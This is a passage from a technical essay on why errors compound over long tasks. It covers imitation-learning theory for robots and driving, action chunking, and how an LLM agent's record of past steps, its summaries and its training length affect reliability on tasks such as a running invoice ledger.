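where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action at step t. Adding up the logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so this loss rewards a policy for fitting whole runs. Simply counting wrong actions does not. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

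8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The run length T does not appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

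This depends on several assumptions:

- The set Π has to contain the expert's policy.
- The total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer, as when a car earns one point for arriving. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, which is still better than the square.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and the penalty returns. DAgger can still do better than plain imitation in that case.

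When all these conditions hold, no method of questioning the expert during training improves the guarantee in general. An expert that acts partly at random is harder to imitate, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length if every step can earn a point.

The paper's experimental results mostly match the theorem. The learner's shortfall did not grow with length for a simulated walking figure, and it shrank slightly for the Atari game Beamrider. Each learner had the same network design as the expert it copied, which guaranteed that the first assumption was true. The shortfall did grow in a third test, where the learner had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer sequences.

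The first assumption is the most doubtful in practice, since nobody can check that a network can represent a human driver exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that, in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, the error of plain imitation depended strongly on task length, while DAgger's depended on it less. Comparing these results with the experiments of Foster and colleagues, the paper suggests that error grows with length mainly because no policy available to the agent matches the expert, rather than because there are too few demonstrations. If so, recording more hours of good driving would not solve the problem.

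*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if noise corrupts the expert's demonstrated actions, every method that learns only from recordings does exponentially worse as tasks get longer, in the worst case. The factor is roughly 1/(1 − η)ᵀ, where η is the noise rate and T is the number of steps. With 5% noise and 100 steps, that is about 170.

Text generation has the same problem as the car, under the name exposure bias. A language model learns to predict the next token of texts that people wrote, so in training the text before each token is always correct. In use, the model continues text that it wrote itself, mistakes included. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model with error rate ε during such training makes on the order of εT² mistakes over T outputs. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in use, compared with 0.1 in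 training. Language models normally train with the logarithmic loss and use the same parameters at every position, so two of the conditions for avoiding the penalty hold. Whether the model can also represent the source of its training text is less clear. (Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more when its record contains its own earlier errors, is closely related.)

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

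In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that an imitator's error can grow far faster than εT² when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel or a robot arm's joints. This can happen even in stable systems, where small errors should be harmless because the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control.

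In some of these systems, if the learned policy is smooth, has no memory and adds at most a fixed amount of randomness, its error after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the smallest error achievable on the demonstrations, until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. For some systems that are unstable when left alone, the factor is 2ᵀ, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid it, whatever kind of policy it produces. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.001 then grows to 1 in ten steps.

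The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In both, the expert never strays in one particular direction, so the demonstrations contain no examples of correcting a deviation in that direction. In a simple version of the example, each step multiplies such a deviation by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second, where a is the strength of the response to it. The first expert uses a = −1.5 and the second uses a = 0.875, so each would cancel the deviation in one step. The learner cannot tell which system it is in, so its best compromise is a = −0.3125, which multiplies the size of the deviation by about 1.19 per step in both systems. A deviation of 0.001 then grows to 1 in about 40 steps.

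Both systems are stable when left alone, so a learner that did nothing would be safe. But the learner has to copy the expert in the direction the demonstrations show, and this cancels the interaction between the two directions that kept sideways deviations small.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. During training, the policies' error on held-out demonstrations fell, but their error when controlling the system rose. Over a long run, random actions kept the system closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies did.

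### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the chance that the learner ever chooses a different action from the expert's. If the possible actions are "left", "straight" and "right", enough data can bring that chance close to zero. But if the action is an angle, steering 2.01 degrees where the expert steers 2.00 counts as a different action, and the learner will differ from the expert at practically every step, however much data it has.

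Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a simple case. From n exact samples of a function whose slope is bounded, a learner can predict its values to within about 1/n, but its chance of predicting a new value exactly is zero. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues still holds here but is useless, because it doesn't rule out losing the whole reward. So the logarithmic loss removes the length penalty where exact copying is possible. Errors can grow exponentially where the learner can only come close, because the system can amplify the small deviations made at every step.

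Rounding angles to whole degrees makes exact copying possible again, but the rounding error can grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies how to control that error.

The exponential result also describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a walking figure with continuous actions, and its results did not get worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues themselves prove that plain imitation avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, even in systems that are unstable when left alone.

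### Predicting several actions at once

Most modern robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before taking another. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems act for as long as half a second to a second without a new observation. This often raises success rates, even though it seems unwise.

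*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on stability. The problem in the example above came from the learner repeatedly responding to its own deviations. It does not respond to them during a chunk, so they fade if the system is stable when left alone. The paper proves that once chunks exceed a fairly short minimum length, the total error over a run of any length stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations.

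Chunking can do harm in systems that are not stable on their own. It ruined performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Robot arms are usually stable because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. That controller's settings also affect the risk of failure, so two robots with the same imitation error can fail at different rates. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, derives limits on this risk that are tightest for soft, heavily damped controllers and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones.

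Two papers from August 2026 suggest that stability is not the main reason chunking helps in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that, in a suite of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the best predictor of a person's action was the camera image from ten steps earlier, probably because people take time to react. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did at least as well as chunking. Acting on old images also reduces compounding error, so this result does not rule out stability as the explanation, but it does show that the policy need not commit to a sequence of actions. In other tasks, they found that chunking also helps because the policy learns to predict the same action from several different moments, which makes it behave like an average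 of several policies.

Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator instead. They trained policies that saw only the last two camera frames and had them carry out actions in chunks of 1 to 15 before looking again. When the demonstrator was a program whose actions depended only on the current state, looking again after every action generally worked best. When the demonstrator's actions also depended on the past, as people's do, longer chunks helped. Two frames cannot show, for example, how long a person has already paused before reaching for an object. On a furniture-assembly task, measures that reduce compounding error affected the results much less than changing the demonstrator did. Once a policy could see enough of its own history, chunking no longer helped.

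This conflicts with a result from Zhang and colleagues, who found that chunking helped greatly on a task where the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment either had too few demonstrations (100 or fewer), which would have inflated compounding error, or used an unsuitable expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time. If the first explanation is right, chunking reduces compounding error mainly when data are scarce. In any case, the success of chunking on a robot is weak evidence that compounding error caused the robot's earlier failures.

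### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Another remedy is to make the expert visit states it would normally avoid. In the driving example, a motor could nudge the steering wheel at random while the expert drives. The recording would then contain off-centre views and the expert's corrections.

Zhang and colleagues found that two details of this method matter. First, the recording must store the action the expert intended, without the added noise. On HalfCheetah, with noise that shifted each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, training on the intended actions improved performance, while training on the noisy ones badly harmed it. Second, the data should include some undisturbed runs, because noise pulls the expert away from its normal path, which the learner also needs to know. They prove that when half the runs are disturbed, the error grows at most in proportion to T, provided that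 the system is smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. This holds even for systems that are unstable when left alone. The exponential result does not apply because it assumes that the learner sees only the expert's normal runs.

In simulation, training on a single round of noisy data worked as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah. On a simulated humanoid, noise worked reliably, while DAgger sometimes did worse because the learned policies performed so badly that the learner gained little from the states they visited.

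A real robot may not tolerate random nudges, for example when it is carrying a full glass, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their kind of noise may not suit highly dexterous robots. The original DAgger is also awkward to use on real robots, because a person has to specify the correct joint movements for an arm they aren't controlling. A common variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person watch and take over when the robot is about to fail, and adds the takeover to the training data. The person can then focus on mistakes the robot actually makes. But a retrained policy makes different mistakes, so the person has to do further rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much those rounds add once noisy demonstrations have covered the states around the expert's path.

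## Does an agent's record of its past steps make the next step worse?

The drifting car got into trouble because its own mistakes changed what it saw. A language-model agent can have a similar problem because it reads its record of past steps before each action. If the ledger agent misreads invoice 40, the wrong line stays in that record.

The agent might then do worse on invoice 200 than on invoice 1 for two reasons. A long record may be harder to use whatever it contains, or errors in the record may make the agent more likely to err again (self-conditioning). If only length matters, 199 flawless entries do as much harm as 199 entries full of mistakes, and a shorter record should help. A long but correct record is harmless if only errors matter.

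### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task to separate these two effects. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "drive" stands for 12 and "alone" for −30, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and −18. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it can only go wrong in execution.

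The first test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, about 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then.

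Step accuracy fell as the runs went on. This measure compares each total with the model's own previous total, whether or not that previous total was right, so one early mistake carried forward cannot explain the fall. The models were getting worse at looking up a number and adding it.

To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured step accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is right, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Any further loss at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, because the length hasn't changed.

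Both effects showed up. The length effect shrank as models got bigger, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But even these models did worse as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model that has seen three correct worked examples is likely to produce a fourth, and a model that has seen a page of wrong sums may well produce another wrong one. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size didn't help.

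### Why thinking models did better

The error effect disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals did not remove it either, and it used up the context window faster and introduced new arithmetic errors.

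Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Alternatively, the protection may come from what the record leaves out, because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns and the model works out each new turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

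Thinking also let models carry out far more steps within a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six numbers at once with 80% accuracy. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Taking a majority vote over many answers given without reasoning helped only slightly.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, give reason to doubt that thinking is a general fix. They showed reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check those solutions, and then asked for a new one. On AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems chosen to be fairly hard for the models, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points on any of the four competitions tested, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about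 four.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure more than solutions written from scratch did.

The Qwen3 family appears in both studies, so the results probably differ because of what the context contained. Sinha and colleagues planted bare totals from earlier turns, whereas Cheng and colleagues supplied whole solutions to the problem at hand. Reinforcement learning evidently does not make a model immune to wrong reasoning in its context. This supports the idea that removing old reasoning explains much of the result in the running-sum task. It also suggests that a thinking agent could still go wrong when it retries a failed subtask with the failed attempt in its context.

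### Planting errors in more realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside their own task, by searching another group's annotated logs of failed runs for cases where an agent repeated its earlier mistakes until it failed. They estimated that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (research questions that need tools) resembled self-conditioning.

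A link between repeated mistakes and final failure is weak evidence that the mistakes cause the failure, because a hard task can produce both. The running-sum task avoids this problem but leaves out much of what real agents face. It has one correct answer at each step and few possible actions, and its strict task accuracy measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40% of the time when its record contained no failed actions, and 7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record. To separate the effect of the record from the difficulty of the task, they stopped runs a quarter or halfway through and continued each one from the same state, with the same number of actions left but a different record. They added one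 to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house to some records, and the same number of neutral turns, with the same number of tokens, to others.

| Turns added to the record | Change in success, neutral turns | Change in success, failed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 to −2.3 points | −4.3 to −4.7 points |
| 2 | −3.0 to −3.8 points | −5.7 to −6.0 points |
| 3 | −5.6 to −5.9 points | −8.2 to −8.8 points |

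Both hypotheses are right here. Failed actions lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length, but with three turns added, neutral text alone accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. The extra loss from errors is far smaller than the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. Part of that gap must come from harder tasks, though the worst runs may also contain many more than three failures.

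An agent's scaffold usually records a failed tool call along with its error message so that the model can learn from it. Gumaan (2026) found in *Feedback That Backfires* that this record made six small models more likely to repeat the call. When the model had four actions to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying the wording of the call, regardless of the message that followed. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the bad call. None of the models had more than 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models copied less,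 so the effect is probably smaller in current agents.

Deletion worked better in ALFWorld, where removing one failed action raised success by 2 to 2.5 points and removing two raised it by 14 to 20. The one-action and two-action results come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the record. Whether a failed action is worth keeping may depend on what has happened since. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from this idea in *When to Forget* and compare keeping, compressing and removing the same piece of history at different points in a run.

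Larger models also repeat themselves. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question again, without feedback, after a wrong answer attributed to the model. Performance dropped by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In smaller models, performance dropped by at least another 14% when the conversation contained the mistake five times instead of once.

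A model may repeat an answer simply because it was asked the same question twice, but each invoice in the ledger job is new. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which comes closer to that case, the experimenters put a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own earlier turn and then asked a different question. The earlier answer shifted the odds of the next one, though the conversation contained no instruction to be consistent.

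### When the record is long but correct

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context length when the context contained no errors. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy fell even when the filler was blank space. It also fell when the experimenters blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question had changed.

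The effect varied widely between models and tasks. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems but nothing on adding three numbers from a list. Gemini gained 6 points on the school problems, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 on multiple-choice questions. These models are old by late-2026 standards. Sinha and colleagues had also already found that large models could cope with 100 turns of correct history.

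*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop. Agents first did one task on the live web, such as finding hotels near an airport. The experimenters then added records of unrelated tasks and asked for something that depended on the first task, such as restaurants near "that airport". Without the unrelated records, agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. With 150,000 tokens in the context, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, and that of o4-mini, a thinking model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

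Other things besides length changed in that experiment. The agent had to find one earlier detail in a record filled with unrelated tasks, and it started on the website where the last of those tasks had ended. Many agents continued that last task. Across all the lengths tested, GPT-4.1 never got back to the right website in 72% of its runs. The result is a good reason to be cautious about leaving an agent's whole history in its context, but it is weak evidence about how the same amount of relevant, correct text would affect the agent.

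Where extra text interrupts an agent's work can matter more than how much text there is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a 400-step ledger task with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to number the entry, add two integers and flag any code it had seen before. The numbering never went wrong in 20 runs. When Serval put roughly 800 tokens of irrelevant text before each new record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model's additions were about as accurate as before. A shorter block listing the codes already seen, which was relevant to the task, also broke the numbering in every run.

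*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on the same instructions, given either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was 90% when the instructions came all at once and 65% when they came in pieces. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts widened a lot. Models guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early and kept relying on it after new information had shown it to be wrong. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations, so a long context cannot be the main cause.

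*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited benchmark, found no decline with length. It tested six models on software projects of 10,000 to a million tokens, and their comprehension scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites the benchmark as evidence that performance falls ever faster as conversations grow, but the benchmark's results do not show this. They are also poor evidence that length is harmless, because the projects grew while conversations were limited to 50 turns. The agents could also search for the files they needed, and the scaffold compressed older material. The comprehension score measures things like consistent naming and the variety of tools used, rather than whether the finished software works.

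### What happens when the record is shortened

If long records do harm, cutting them should help. Mittal tested this on three of the four artificial tasks described earlier (account balances, a changing variable and text edits), using three versions of each problem. The table shows how much the log-odds of success fell each time the number of steps doubled.

| Version | What the model received | Change in log-odds per doubling | Odds of success multiplied by |
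|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | One instruction per turn, with all earlier turns | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Shortened history | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent turns | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Single prompt | All instructions at once | −0.40 | 0.67 |

Success fell faster with the shortened history than with the full one, and the full history did best at every task length. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, drives the decline, and warns companies against shortening the history to save money.

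The warning is sensible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow because, as Mittal acknowledges, shortening the record also removed information that the model had produced earlier in the run. A model that loses an account balance will get the next sum wrong however well it copes with short texts. The result shows that this way of shortening the record did more harm than good on these tasks, but the record's length may still have done some harm.

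Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result in the running-sum task. When they kept only the most recent turns in context, the models completed more steps before failing, and shorter windows worked better. In that task, the last total contains everything the next step needs from the past, so older turns could only hurt performance. The same is true for an agent balancing one account, but an agent that must also spot duplicate invoices needs a record of the earlier ones.

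Serval's experiment supports the same conclusion. In one follow-up, irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in 15 of 20 runs. When each message also included the correct last number, supplied from outside the model, the numbering failed in none. The reminder made the context slightly longer, but the number the model needed was correct and nearby.

The single-prompt version also offers a hint, but only a hint, that self-conditioning was weak on these tasks. With no earlier turns, the model had no record of past answers to imitate, yet success fell about as fast as with the full history. If past errors caused a large part of the decline, success should have fallen more slowly with the single prompt. It did, but the difference was well within chance, and the single-prompt version started from a lower level of success.

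### How a summary loses facts

When the context window fills up, most scaffolds ask the model to summarise the oldest text rather than simply cutting it off. Qiu and colleagues built a scaffold, modelled on commercial coding assistants, that shortens the context in stages. When the window is 40% full, the scaffold replaces files the agent has not used recently with outlines. At 60%, the model summarises older turns, and only the first two and last three stay word for word. At 95%, the scaffold keeps only the last two turns, the current state of the project and the three most recently used files. The summaries are four to ten times shorter than the text they replace.

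The agent has to write the summary before it knows which facts will matter. Suppose the ledger agent reduces its first fifty invoices to one line: "Invoices 1 to 50 entered, balance 14,310, continue with 51." That is enough to add the next amount. But if invoice 87 is a second copy of invoice 12, the agent can't tell from its record, and the company may pay twice. If the agent misread invoice 40, the balance in the summary is wrong, and the record no longer contains the entry that would have revealed the mistake. Later summaries then build on this one.

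Wang, Bai and colleagues describe the same danger when an agent saves tables, partly edited code and working assumptions early in a run. The agent treats them as correct in later steps, so the final result can be consistent but wrong.

Summarising can also fail outright. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a computer's command line, describes a training run in which the requested summary length did not match the space available, so 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The scaffold fell back on a short fragment of the history, and agents repeated work they had already finished. They hit their time limit more often, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, which could have been mistaken for more useful work.

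A model can fail to use the right facts even when its record keeps them. *DeLoop* (2026), which trains agents to stop repeating themselves, reports that loops persisted even when summaries were designed to preserve past actions. In Serval's ledger, the record was complete, but the model still missed 20 of 80 repeated codes that had first appeared 150 steps earlier.

### Rising errors within runs, falling hazard across runs

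Mittal found that average step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and took this to mean that the hazard rate was rising. This seems to conflict with the falling hazard rate that Ord accepted for AI agents, which would make failure less likely as a run goes on.

That depends on how a study scores steps taken after a mistake. In another experiment, Serval inserted an entry number that was ten too high into the model's record partway through each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number. It added one correctly at every later step, so each step was right by the measure Sinha and colleagues use, but every later number was wrong. If a study scores steps against the true answer, average accuracy will fall during a run even if the chance of a new mistake never changes. Mittal does not say which way of scoring produced the 0.58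 and 0.44, but reports that agents rarely recovered after a first error, so carried-over mistakes may explain part of the drop. They do not explain the fall that Sinha and colleagues measured, because that measure counts a correct addition to a wrong number as right.

Self-conditioning and a falling hazard can also coexist because they concern different parts of a run. The hazard rate covers only runs that have not yet failed. If any mistake counts as a failure, the records of those runs contain no errors for the agent to condition on. Self-conditioning can therefore do harm only after the first mistake, by causing more errors and making recovery less likely. Before then, only a longer record or harder steps can raise the risk.

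The hazard for the whole group can fall even if the risk rises within every run. Suppose the company's 1,000 ledger runs are again half with typed invoices and half with blurry scans, but the chance of misreading an invoice now starts at 1% for typed invoices and 20% for scans, and goes up by a fifth of its starting value after every ten invoices. After 30 invoices, every run still going is 60% more likely to fail at its next invoice than it was at the start. Yet the share of surviving runs that fail at the next invoice has dropped from 10.5% to 1.6%, because almost all the runs with scans have already failed.

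Serval's ledger avoids both sources of confusion by following runs of the same kind step by step and counting only the first error of each type. Among runs that had not yet made an error in recognising duplicates, the chance of making one rose about sixfold after step 200, from 0.0019 to 0.011 per step. The numbering stayed perfect, and the additions showed no clear change. Late in the run, the model was no worse at recognising codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It had trouble with codes from much further back, which could only come up late in the run, and it began to mistake new codes for old ones as the list of earlier codes grew.

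## Can an agent trained on short tasks learn to do long ones?

A developer could prepare the ledger agent for jobs of two hundred invoices by training it on jobs of that length, but long practice runs take a lot of computation, and an agent that is still learning almost never gets through one without a mistake. Training on ten invoices at a time would take much less computation, and it would be enough if the skill carried over to longer jobs. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for success on inputs or tasks longer than any in training. They studied it in small neural networks before anyone built agents out of large language models.

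### Commands, parity and counting

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to translate commands into sequences of actions. The commands came from SCAN, their small language of 20,910 commands. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times over, so it takes eight actions, and "jump around right thrice" takes 24. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on all the commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The network design that had done best across all their experiments got 13.8% right, and the best design for this test got 20.8%.

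The long commands contained no new words. Part of the difficulty was ending the output at the right point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, the better network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, though its accuracy still fell from 96% on commands that needed 24 actions to 23% on those that needed 48. The other network succeeded only on some commands of eight or nine words. In training, every command that needed 20 or more actions had eight or nine words, so the network had probably learned to give long answers only to long commands, and not to short ones such as "jump around left thrice", which has four words but needs 24 actions.

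A rule like this is a shortcut, meaning it gives the right answers in training for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found another shortcut in Google's LaMDA language models. The task, called parity, was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or an odd number of ones. A person can do this for a string of any length by reading from left to right and remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. The models trained on strings of 10 to 21 digits and did almost perfectly within that range, but their accuracy fell on longer strings. A model with 64 billion parameters did about as badly as one with 244 million.

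To see what the models had learned, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 digits and varied only the number of ones. The answers were always right with 10 to 20 ones, as in training, but no better than guesses outside that range. Anil and colleagues infer that the models were counting all the ones at once and converting the total into an answer, instead of keeping track digit by digit. This would explain the failures, because the models had only learned to convert totals between 10 and 20.

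Teaching the models to write down the running answer after each digit did not solve the problem. On longer strings they made mistakes even in the early steps, which they got right on short strings. Compounding error cannot explain those early mistakes, because few errors had built up by then. The models did much better on long problems when the prompt included a few worked examples with the steps written out.

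Anil and colleagues trained copies of the same model on the same data with different settings, such as the learning rate. The copies did equally well on short strings but very differently on long ones, so tests at the training length could not show which copies would do well on long strings.

A model trained on short tasks can sometimes do longer ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a model to count from one number to another. Given "2, 5", it should output "2, 3, 4, 5" and then stop. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it could count through sequences of 100 almost perfectly. The starting and ending numbers were random values between 0 and 155, so short sequences had already shown the model how to get from each number to the next, and only the total length was new.

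Zhou and colleagues invented a small programming language, RASP-L, that allows only operations that are easy for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They conjecture that a transformer's skill is likely to carry over to longer tasks if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program also fits the training data. For counting, the program reads the last number written, stops if it equals the end number, and otherwise writes the next number. If every training sequence had exactly 50 numbers, "stop after 50 numbers" would fit the data just as well, and by their conjecture the model might learn that instead. Training on sequences of different lengths prevents this because the 50-number rule no longer fits the data.

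Parity is hard for a transformer because the obvious method uses a loop, and RASP-L has no loops. Zhou and colleagues changed how the model received the digits and wrote out its steps, which let what it learned about parity carry over to longer strings.

A model can also depend on where things appear in its input. Some transformers learn a separate set of numbers for each position in a text, and those for position 90 get no training if every training text stops at position 50. Zhou and colleagues packed several sequences into each training text, so the same counting step came up at many positions. Anil and colleagues similarly padded short strings with dummy symbols in a parity task. The padding helped, but longer strings still caused serious problems, so position was only part of the explanation.

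A ledger agent could easily learn such shortcuts. If every practice job has ten invoices, the agent may learn to close the books after the tenth one instead of when the mailbox is empty, and it would still pass every test with ten invoices.

### Following longer instructions

In these experiments, a network turned an input into an output, and no environment responded to what it did. An agent also has to keep its place in a task while its surroundings change. *Reinforcement Learning of Implicit and Explicit Control Flow in Instructions* (Brooks, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a small world based on the game Minecraft. The instructions were short programs, with lines such as "while more iron than gold, mine iron", and the agent earned a reward only for completing all of them in the right order. It trained on instructions of 1 to 10 lines and was tested on instructions of 11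 to 50 lines.

Three existing designs failed completely on the longer instructions. One tracked its position in the instructions with a pointer that could move any number of lines at a time. The agent eventually stopped using the instructions and chose subtasks by how common they had been in training.

Brooks and colleagues' agent chose where to move the pointer by looking at what the lines contained. When the condition of an "if" was false, for example, it could look for the matching "endif", however many lines away it was. Its performance still fell as instructions got longer, but much less than that of the three existing designs. It also did best in a second world, based on StarCraft, where enemies destroyed finished buildings and the agent had to go back and rebuild them. There it trained on instructions of up to 5 lines and was tested on instructions of 6 to 25.

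This is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle instructions five times as long as those in training, at least in a very simple world. But the designers knew to expect the agent to use the length of a jump as a shortcut, and built it so that it couldn't. Developers of general-purpose agents rarely know in advance which shortcuts matter.

### What a time limit hides

Brooks and colleagues gave their agent 30 steps for every line of instructions, so it had more time to follow longer instructions. Many training set-ups instead use one fixed limit, and an agent can't earn a reward for a solution that takes longer than the limit.

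*What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024) describes an algebra task in which an agent tries to simplify the description of a mathematical object through a series of permitted moves. An agent limited to 200 or 400 moves can't solve a problem that needs more, however long it trains. A much higher limit slowed training. Varying the limit during training helped the agent solve some problems that a simple search program could not.

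A limit also keeps the agent away from situations that arise only late in a run. The ledger agent, for example, may receive a duplicate of an invoice from weeks ago, which cannot happen in a ten-invoice episode that starts with an empty ledger. This doesn't always matter. Pardo and colleagues' hopper, trained in 200-step episodes, kept going for much longer, presumably because one hop is much like another.

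A trainer could start some short episodes from a ledger that already has 190 lines. These would cover many situations from late in the task with little compute, as long as the prepared ledgers resemble the ones the agent would produce, including its mistakes.

### Reaching distant goals

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent that can reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. Suppose a robot has learned the shortest route between any two points in a building that are less than 10 metres apart.

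1. A goal just under 20 metres away has a waypoint on the shortest route that is less than 10 metres from the robot.
2. Suppose the robot always takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards such a waypoint. It already acts correctly towards the waypoint, so it now acts correctly towards the goal as well.
3. The robot can therefore reach any goal within 20 metres. The same argument then extends this to 40 metres, 80 metres and so on.

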